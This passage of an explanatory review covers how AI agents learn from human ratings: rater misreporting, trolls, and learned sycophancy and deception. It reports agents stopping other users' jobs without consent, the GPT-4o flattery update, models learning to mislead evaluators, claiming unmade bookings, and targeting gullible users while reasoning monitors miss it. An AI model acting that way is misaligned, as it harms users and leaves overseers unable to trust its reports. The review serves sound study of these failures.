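| Release queue | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Release queue | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the joint orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the separate agents did.

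With the shared computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. This resembles free-riding, but an inactive agent also left its own user's jobs undone, so its inactivity didn't clearly benefit that user. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so a good result for the group doesn't mean that all its members were treated well.

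Many failures came from timing rather than conflicting goals. In the joint orders, the agent that made the final purchase had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but in a third to a half of cases it paid before the message reached it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the block.

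The study compares ways of serving a group, but nobody rated or retrained the agents, so it doesn't test whether users could control the coordinator. A coordinator that aims for the highest total could put the same person's jobs last every night, and that person would have no agent of their own to object.

Separate agents did much better when they had a common standard to follow. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and ranked everyone's jobs by value. In groups of four and eight, these teams beat the coordinator. For the release queue, they told every agent the release manager's order of priority and had a lead announce which piece of code to drop. In a small test, both models reached 97% of the best possible value, and Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead. These agents still worked for different users, but the release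 manager had already decided whose work came first, so they no longer had to settle that themselves.

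## Raters who misreport or sabotage

A rater who wants something different from everyone else can often get closer to it by giving a false rating. Suppose ten people rate an assistant's jokes from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average score to set how often it jokes. Nine of them give 6, and the tenth thinks 5 is right. If she honestly gives 5, the average is 5.9, but if she gives 0, it is 5.4, which is closer to what she wants. She exaggerates because the other nine scores keep the average above 5, not because she wants to ruin the assistant. If all ten people wanted 5, she would have no reason to exaggerate.

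If the developer uses the median, the middle score when all the scores are in order, raters can't pull the result toward what they want by exaggerating. Suppose five people give 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, so that the median is 6. The person who gave 4 would like a lower result, but changing her score to 0 leaves the median at 6. She can move it only by giving more than 6, which raises it.

### Exaggerating with comparisons

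Raters can also gain by misreporting when they only rank answers. In the earlier spreadsheet example, sixty people want the corrected formula (A), forty want a full lesson (B), and everyone's second choice is the formula with a short explanation (C). Under the Borda count, which ordinary reward models tend to follow, the winner depends on who misreports.

| Who misreports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
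| Nobody | 120 | 80 | 100 | A |
| The forty rank C first | 120 | 40 | 140 | C |
| The forty rank C first and the sixty rank C last | 120 | 100 | 80 | A |
| The sixty rank C last | 120 | 140 | 40 | B |

If only the forty misreport, they get an answer worth 0.8 to them instead of 0, and the average value for all one hundred people rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A false rating can therefore do some good. But if the sixty rank C last because they expect the forty to misreport, and the forty then report honestly, everyone gets the full lesson, which is worth nothing to the sixty.

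*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on learned voting rules, suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, such as those that always pick the Condorcet winner. Under such a rule, the forty people's misreporting fails because sixty people still prefer A to C.

Raters who make comparisons have no scale to exaggerate on, but they can pretend to be more certain than they are. In the earlier version with hesitant raters, C won, but A would have won if the sixty had picked it over C every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, under a standard model of hesitant choice, raters always gain from this pretence in pooled training, and they gain more the more they pretend.

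They also proved that honest reporting becomes the best strategy once everyone's choices are completely decisive. This holds for an agent that picks each of two answers about as often as the raters did. If the developer instead trains the agent to always give the highest-scoring answer, raters can again gain by misreporting, as in the table.

Most users of a chatbot don't know how their ratings are combined, but they can still exaggerate them. For example, a user who thinks an answer deserves three stars might give it one in the hope of being noticed.

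### What strategyproofness costs

A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it, in slightly simplified form, as

Jᵢ(π(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ)) ≥ Jᵢ(π(D̃ᵢ, D₋ᵢ)).

Dᵢ is rater *i*'s honest ratings, D̃ᵢ is any false ratings from rater *i*, and D₋ᵢ is everyone else's ratings. π is the policy that training produces from these ratings, and Jᵢ is the average value of that policy to rater *i*, measured by that rater's true preferences.

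Two methods designed for raters with different preferences can reward a rater for misreporting. Suppose Priya values only brevity and Tom values only examples. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for examples. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks A. Now suppose Priya pretends to dislike examples as much as she likes brevity. Her reported value for A falls to 0, which lowers A's total to 0.5, and B wins with 0.75. Priya's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Tom's falls from 0.5 to 0.

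The same lie works against a method that picks the option that is best for whoever is worst off. Suppose Tom gives both qualities a weight of one half. A is then worth 0.5 to each of them, while B is worth 0.75 to Priya and 0.375 to Tom, so the method should pick A. But Priya's lie makes her look worst off under A, with a value of 0, so the method picks B.

In a larger group, a single liar can do much more damage. Suppose 99 people mildly prefer a useful answer to a nearly useless one full of emoji. Nobody cares about emoji, but a 100th rater would benefit very slightly from the useless answer, so he claims to love emoji as strongly as the method allows. In this example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, his claim slightly outweighs the honest preferences of the other 99 combined. The agent learns to give the useless answer and loses nearly all the benefit it could have provided.

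The paper proves that with *k* raters, any method that prevents all such gains (a "strategyproof" method) achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total in the worst case. The proof builds on Gibbard's result that a strategyproof voting rule must let one fixed voter decide, consider only two fixed options, or choose by lottery among rules of these kinds.

Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all value the same second choice at 0.99. The second choice would give a total value of 9.9, but a rule that follows any one rater would pick that rater's favourite, for a total of 1.

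This bound allows raters to have any preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues found more options by assuming that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. The developer can then hold a separate vote on each choice the agent faces, or let a randomly selected person decide each time. Only the direction of a vote counts, so exaggerating has no effect. A single trained model can closely approximate the random method's average results.

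The random method can still lose almost all the achievable welfare in the worst case, when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference for the opposite. This pattern didn't arise in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the method lost only a limited share of welfare in them. However, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data were worse off than if the agent had chosen between answers by tossing a coin.

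### A method based on medians

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is almost strategyproof:

1. It estimates from each rater's comparisons how much weight they give to each feature of an answer, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights.
3. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins.

In the emoji example, 99 raters give emoji a weight of zero, so the median weight is zero no matter how strongly the liar claims to like them.

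The guarantee requires the agent to be able to vary every feature independently. It would have to be able to make an answer as short as possible while including as many examples as possible, which is often unrealistic. It also requires a lot of data from every rater. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per rater, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*). When *k* raters are honest, the method's shortfall from the best policy is at most roughly proportional to

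√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*).

The second term grows with the number of raters. If there are ten times as many raters, the developer needs a hundred times as many comparisons from each rater to keep the term constant. A small panel of paid annotators might provide that many, but users who give feedback only twice a year won't.

The shortfall also shrinks with more raters only if the median approaches the average, which doesn't happen when opinions are lopsided. Suppose sixty people give jokes a weight of 0.1 and forty give them −1. The average is −0.34, so the agent should avoid jokes, but the median is 0.1, so it jokes as much as it can. The median resists liars because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, which also means that a minority's serious complaint gets no extra weight.

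### Charging raters for their influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting strong opinions count but charging raters for the effect of their reports on others. Its example shows how a rater can gain by exaggerating when there is no charge. One rater wants the agent to favour an answer 60% of the time, and all the others want 20%. The aggregation rule uses the lowest support any rater reports for each answer, and honest reports produce 33%. If the first rater claims to want 87%, the result rises to the 60% they actually want, no matter how many raters disagree.

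Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Each rater pays

charge = others' dissatisfaction with the result − the least dissatisfaction they could have had without this rater.

The assistant's jokes give a simple illustration. Let each person's dissatisfaction be the square of the difference between the result and what they want. The average score then minimises the group's total dissatisfaction, and the tenth rater, who wants 5, faces these costs:

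| Her score | Average | Her dissatisfaction | Her charge | Her total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (honest) | 5.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 5.4 | 0.16 | 3.24 | 3.40 |

A rater who exaggerates still gets closer to what she wants, but the charge exceeds her gain. Park and colleagues proved that honesty is always the best strategy under their mechanism, and that the result maximises the group's welfare as the mechanism defines it.

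They suggest that governments could impose the charge through taxes, or that AI companies could include it in what they pay annotators. An annotator might accept a deduction as part of a contract. But ordinary users already have a reason to free-ride on other people's ratings, and very few would pay to press a thumbs-down button. The developer would also need to know how much money a disappointing answer is worth to each user.

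The charge also falls mainly on honest dissenters. If everyone in the example is honest, the tenth rater pays 0.09 and each of the other nine pays about 0.001.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical", and *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes even contracts and performance tests as infeasible for anonymous users. Rawat points to older schemes that pay people for honest opinions when there is no right answer to check. One of these, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. It charges no one, but raters must also predict other people's answers, which is a lot to ask of ordinary users.

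### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Charges and strategyproof rules assume that raters want an agent that is useful to them, but a troll may enjoy damaging it. In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, to adults in the United States and let them rate its messages. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied how such a system could learn from helpful users and ignore trolls.

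The researchers' main test used simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half of the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 messages and measured its error rate on correctly labelled messages.

| Training data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% |
| Half trolls, no filter | 31% |
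| Half trolls, after removing suspicious users | 23% |
| Half trolls, after removing suspicious labels | 19% |
| Half trolls, after removing both | 12% |
| Half trolls, after removing exactly the troll data | 8% |

To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the labels in the rest. The best filter removed every label from users who disagreed with the predictions too often, then removed any remaining labels that disagreed with the predictions. Trolls tend to give bad labels repeatedly, so a user's other labels help identify them.

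The filter also removed a lot of good data, since only 54% of what it discarded came from trolls. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. With "gaslight" trolls, who wrote only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe, it raised the error rate from 21% to 28%, perhaps because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages.

The researchers then tested their approach on 527 messages that real people had written to BlenderBot 3. Once again, looking at a user's other messages helped to find the bad ones. But the test covered only messages to the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the method can find dishonest ratings.

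Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, compared users' likes in ordinary and adversarial conversations with a chatbot. They classified 60,128 of 227,637 conversations as adversarial because a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. Paid crowdworkers then judged samples of the chatbot's replies. In ordinary conversations, they approved of 91.7% of the replies that users had liked and 84.8% of those that users hadn't rated. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%. A like from a hostile user was less informative but still useful, so a developer who discarded all hostile users' ratings would lose some honest ones.

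Removing unreliable users raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on users' ratings only slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%. A model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many labels. However, crowdworkers also labelled the test examples, so the comparison favours the model trained on their labels.

The final chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. It learned from both users and crowdworkers, but an experiment with a smaller version suggests that users' ratings were valuable on their own. Training with a reward model that had learned only from users raised the share of good responses from 83.3% to 89.5%. A reward model that had also learned from crowdworkers and safety data raised it to 90.4%. This fuller reward model also did the scoring, which makes the 89.5% more impressive.

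*Users as Annotators* describes a newer way to judge anonymous raters, which is to show them answers from a stronger and a weaker model and trust them more if they prefer the stronger model's. Such checks are still needed because a single ordinary user's feedback can change a model's behaviour for everyone, as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis*.

### Capping one person's influence

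Cobot's designers limited the influence of enthusiastic users by giving each user a separate learner, but a model that learns from everyone at once needs a different limit. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proposes that removing any one voter's ratings should change each result by at most a fixed amount, *L*, so the developer doesn't have to know who is malicious.

Tournesol, a platform where volunteers rate videos for recommendation, uses a cap of this kind. *Solidago* (2022), which describes its scoring system, implies that *n* contributors can raise a video's score to at most

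100 × *nL* / √(1 + (*nL*)²).

With *L* set to 0.1, two contributors can raise a video's score to 19.6 and three can raise it to 28.7. Tournesol recommends only videos that score at least 20, so a video needs at least three supporters to qualify.

A cap makes an attack harder, but somebody with three accounts can still get past this one. Lowering *L* to 0.05 would raise the requirement to five accounts, but it would also make it harder for honest specialists to recommend a video on a rare disease that few other contributors know about. The cap's effectiveness depends on how well the platform prevents duplicate accounts, and stricter checks may discourage people who want to criticise a product anonymously.

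### Reputation weights and removing outliers

A developer can also give more weight to raters with a good record. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a system that updates each worker's weight after every round. It aims to give honest workers more influence or payment in the long run than they could get by misreporting.

There is a good theoretical reason not to pool everyone's ratings equally. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider *M* sources of feedback over *K* rounds, where each source's total deviation from an ideal judge is at most ω. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, their weighted method falls short of the best policy by at most

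√(*K*/*M*) + ω

in total, while a method that pools ratings without weights can lose as much as ω√*K*. With 100 sources, 10,000 rounds and ω = 20, these come to 30 and 2,000. Adding more sources reduces the first term, but no method can eliminate the loss from ω.

This result assumes one ideal judge from whom everyone else deviates. If raters have conflicting interests, no such judge exists, and a reputation score may measure only how often a rater agrees with the majority.

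A filter that removes raters who often disagree with the reward model can mistake a minority for trolls. Suppose the model has learned the majority's taste, a minority honestly wants the opposite on 30% of questions, and everyone makes random errors 10% of the time. A member of the majority then disagrees with the model on 10% of questions, and a member of the minority on 34%. A troll who shares the majority's taste but deliberately reverses a quarter of his ratings disagrees on 30%, so any cutoff low enough to catch him also removes the typical minority member.

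Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that, for 18.6% of prompts, dropping highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. They argue that inconsistent answers often don't express a real preference, which is a reasonable ground for giving those answers less weight. But the reversals don't show which verdicts were right, and a developer who removes these annotators is also deciding whose judgement of harm counts.

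A fairer filter would judge raters only on questions where honest people should agree, such as whether a train time is correct. In the invented example, the minority member disagrees with the model on 10% of these uncontested questions, while the troll still disagrees on 30%, so a cutoff of 20% separates them. But the developer has to know which questions are uncontested, and a patient troll could answer those honestly and lie only about the subject he wants to influence. Ju and colleagues also mention letting trusted users deal with trolls, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism, but they didn't test this. Unlike an automatic filter, a trusted user could ask a dissenter to explain a rating before discarding it.

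## Winning approval without serving the rater

Sincere raters can still teach an agent bad habits, because a rating records approval, which the agent can win without doing good work. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to check her business plan, which contains a serious mistake. The assistant might earn a thumbs-up by finding the mistake, by telling her the plan is brilliant, or by presenting an impressive analysis that doesn't mention it. The policy-gradient rule uses only the action and its rating, so a thumbs-up makes any of these answers more likely.

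### Flattery and concealment without intent

An agent can come to flatter users most of the time even if flattery has only a slight effect on ratings. Suppose it can give the same answer plainly or with a compliment, and at first does each half the time. Plain answers get a thumbs-up 50% of the time and a thumbs-down otherwise, for an average reward of 0. The compliment changes one rating in twenty from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, so flattering answers get a thumbs-up 55% of the time, for an average of 0.1. Under the two-action rule described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.001, about 124,000 ratings would typically raise the share of flattering answers to 95%. If one message in a thousand drew a rating, as with Meta's heart reactions, a chatbot that sent 125 million messages a day would collect that many ratings in a day.

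Concealment pays when raters can't see what went wrong. Suppose an agent tries to book a flight and fails. If it admits this, users give it −0.5 on average, since some of them appreciate the honesty. If it claims to have booked the flight, they give it +1, unless they discover the truth before rating, in which case they give it −1. If the chance of discovery is *q*, a false claim scores

(1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*

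on average. Lying therefore scores better than honesty unless *q* is above 75%. Most travellers would discover the missing booking days after they had rated the conversation.

Both examples can happen without the agent intending anything. A language model's answers vary at random, so some are a little warmer than others, or leave a little more out. If those answers get better ratings, training makes them more common, and the next round starts from there.

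### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed agent is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

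OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. But it calls this an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI's account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

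Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations it used to approve a launch measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

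The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a model has learned to win thumbs-up through flattery, a test that counts those ratings will show an improvement. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they knew OpenAI's written standard for model behavior, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

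OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, it tried to limit the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This is probably the most important change, because the company overruled such a warning in April. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider letting volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It admitted that it hadn't paid enough attention to how many people now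 used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### Do people reward flattery?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that people rate flattering advice more highly, even when it makes them behave worse. *Science* published a later version of the study in March 2026.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so about 47 percentage points more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user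 who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this unconventional but said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

According to Stanford's summary, models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, not a ratio, because it is the average of the gaps for general advice (47 points) and the Reddit posts (51 points).

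The Reddit result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose only posts whose writers people had judged to be in the wrong, so a model answering at random would have sided with the writer half the time. The comparison on general advice is better, although it counts only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's actions, which for a typical model were 885 of the 3,027. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the other answers in various ways.

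They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit and read an AI's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how people's answers differed after they dealt with the flattering AI rather than the critical one.

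| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

An agent trained on these people's ratings would learn to flatter them and would make them less willing to apologise. A company that judged the agent by how many users came back would get the same result.

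The experiments had no neutral version of the AI, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of a model instructed to find them unjustified. The gap between flattery and ordinary honest advice might therefore be smaller than the table suggests. The researchers also asked people what they would do only straight after the conversation, and did not measure what they later did. Still, the result went in the same direction in both experiments, and the published version, with more than 2,400 participants, reached the same conclusion.

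Participants called the flattering and critical versions objective equally often. Many users don't seem to notice flattery, so it is hard to rely on them to correct for it when they rate.

### Errors that evaluators miss

Training can also make an agent better at hiding its errors from the people who check its work. Developers often train against a reward model, and an agent may learn tricks that fool the reward model but not people. People can then spot the problem and reject the answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the more dangerous case in which the tricks fool people too. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

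The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. They trained it separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

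The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and the programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
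|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training rarely made the models' answers more accurate, yet people approved of them more often. With the task-specific reward, the readers made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The reading model got better at inventing statistics and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so people couldn't follow it and had to rely on their tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

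#### A flaw in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found that it cut each passage given to the reading model to fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of them lacked the information needed to choose the correct answer. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the text.

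Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model that could take in the full passages and wrote out its reasoning before answering. They also showed the passages to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the newer model and the written reasoning but restricted the passages as in the original study, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The model, the written reasoning or another of their smaller changes may therefore explain part of the difference from the original result, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test these separately.

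The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. They reply that those judges had other help, which the reward models lacked.

They didn't repeat the human evaluation, the reading task with the task-specific reward, or the full programming experiment. The software had cut off about a third of the problems in the programming task. The original study is still good evidence that people can miss errors in a trained model's work, because its human evaluators did. But it is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. The model in its reading task could rarely work out the right answer, so a persuasive argument was almost the only way to earn a higher reward. A deployed agent can be in that position too, for example when a booking system is broken and the user sees only what the agent writes.

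### Training on feedback from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers used KTO, the method that learns from single verdicts, to train it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

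Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, but they began from about 128,000 different openings in four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs or commit violence, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes gave advice on how to do it.
- In the booking setting, the model tried to make a reservation, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error.
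- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and then rated the chatbot more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- In the politics setting, users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

Before this training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

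In the booking setting, the model learned three ways to avoid admitting failure. It could say that it had made the booking, discourage the user from travelling (for example, by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather), or carry on as if it hadn't tried to book and ask for more details. Users who didn't hear about the error gave better ratings, so these tactics became more common even though no one had put them into the reward.

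#### Targeting 2% of users

In these experiments, every user rewarded harmful answers. That is plausible for the hidden booking error, which anyone could miss, but not for therapy, where many people would value an unwelcome truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Some were gameable, meaning that an agent could get good ratings from them for behaviour that harmed them. The rest gave good ratings for sound advice. Each conversation began with background about the user, which implied that the gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

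Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others good advice. It also learned to target gameable users when their backgrounds differed from other users' in ways that didn't imply gullibility.

A calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose 98% of users give +1 for honesty and −1 for flattery, and the other 2% do the opposite.

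| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Flatters only the 2% | 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00 |
| Flatters everyone | −0.98 + 0.02 = −0.96 |

If the agent can't tell the users apart, it has to either be honest with everyone or flatter everyone, and honesty scores much higher. The ratings of the 98% then protect the 2%. In general, if a share *g* of users are gameable, honesty scores 1 − 2*g* and flattering everyone scores 2*g* − 1, so honesty scores higher when *g* is below one half. But an agent that can recognise the gameable users can score 1 however many there are, by flattering those users and being honest with the rest, and the majority's ratings no longer protect them.

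The agent doesn't need to recognise gameable users perfectly. With these ratings, it gains by flattering anyone who is more likely than not to be gameable. Out of 10,000 users, 200 are gameable and 9,800 are not. Suppose that half of the gameable users mention talking to the chatbot every night, and so do 0.5% of the others. If the agent flatters everyone who mentions this, it gains 2 points on each of 100 gameable users and loses 2 on each of 49 others, so its total score rises by 102. The average score rises only from 0.96 to about 0.97, but training still reinforces the change.

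These differences in score are unrelated to the harm. Perfect targeting raises the average by just 0.04, whether or not some of the flattered users go back to drugs.

The share of conversations with a thumbs-up would rise from 98% to 100%, so the developer could easily mistake the targeting for progress. Reading a sample might not reveal the targeting, because someone who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

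Better rules for combining ratings don't solve this problem. In Community Notes, people with different views rate the same note, so one side can reject what the other enjoys. But in a private conversation, the only rater is the person the agent is flattering, and the 98% who would penalise the flattery never see it.

Targeting depends on the same ability that lets an assistant give some people a corrected formula and others a lesson. Williams and colleagues point out that personalisation gone wrong can look just like a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Attackers usually create backdoors, but here ordinary training on ratings created one.

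Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on the average annotator, but not ones that depend on a particular person's weaknesses.

#### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. First, they mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

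The tests were already poor at detecting the problem. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the differences disappeared. Standard test questions seldom contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that counted harmful conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

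In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling. The filter rarely flagged this, perhaps because a question about the weather looks harmless. Users would also find it harder to detect than a lie, since they would eventually discover that a reservation was missing. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter flagged most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline conversations that remained.

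The researchers also let a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and rarely stated an openly harmful motive. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this doesn't show whether the model meant to manipulate anyone. But a monitor that searched the reasoning for bad intentions would have missed most cases.

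#### How far the results apply

All the users were simulated, and some behaved unrealistically. Williams and colleagues admit this about the advice setting, where simulated users who tried something harmful had a good experience and rewarded the chatbot for it. They didn't test real people because it would have been costly and because encouraging people to harm themselves raises ethical problems. The models were also small and date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, but the largest of these had 27 billion parameters.

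The experiments show that repeated training on ratings can teach a model to find and exploit gameable users, if such users exist and something in the conversation identifies them. They don't show how many real users would reward harmful encouragement, though the studies of personal advice suggest that many ordinary people reward a milder form of it. A larger model might have stronger safety training, but it would probably also be better at working out who it was talking to.

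### Newer models and remedies

Cheng and colleagues tested the models in their study between March and August 2025, and developers have since released several generations. The evidence on these is mixed. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment of AI companies' claims, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported substantial improvements in GPT-5. These are the companies' own results, and Cheng and colleagues found that all 11 models they tested, including GPT-5, endorsed users more often than people did.

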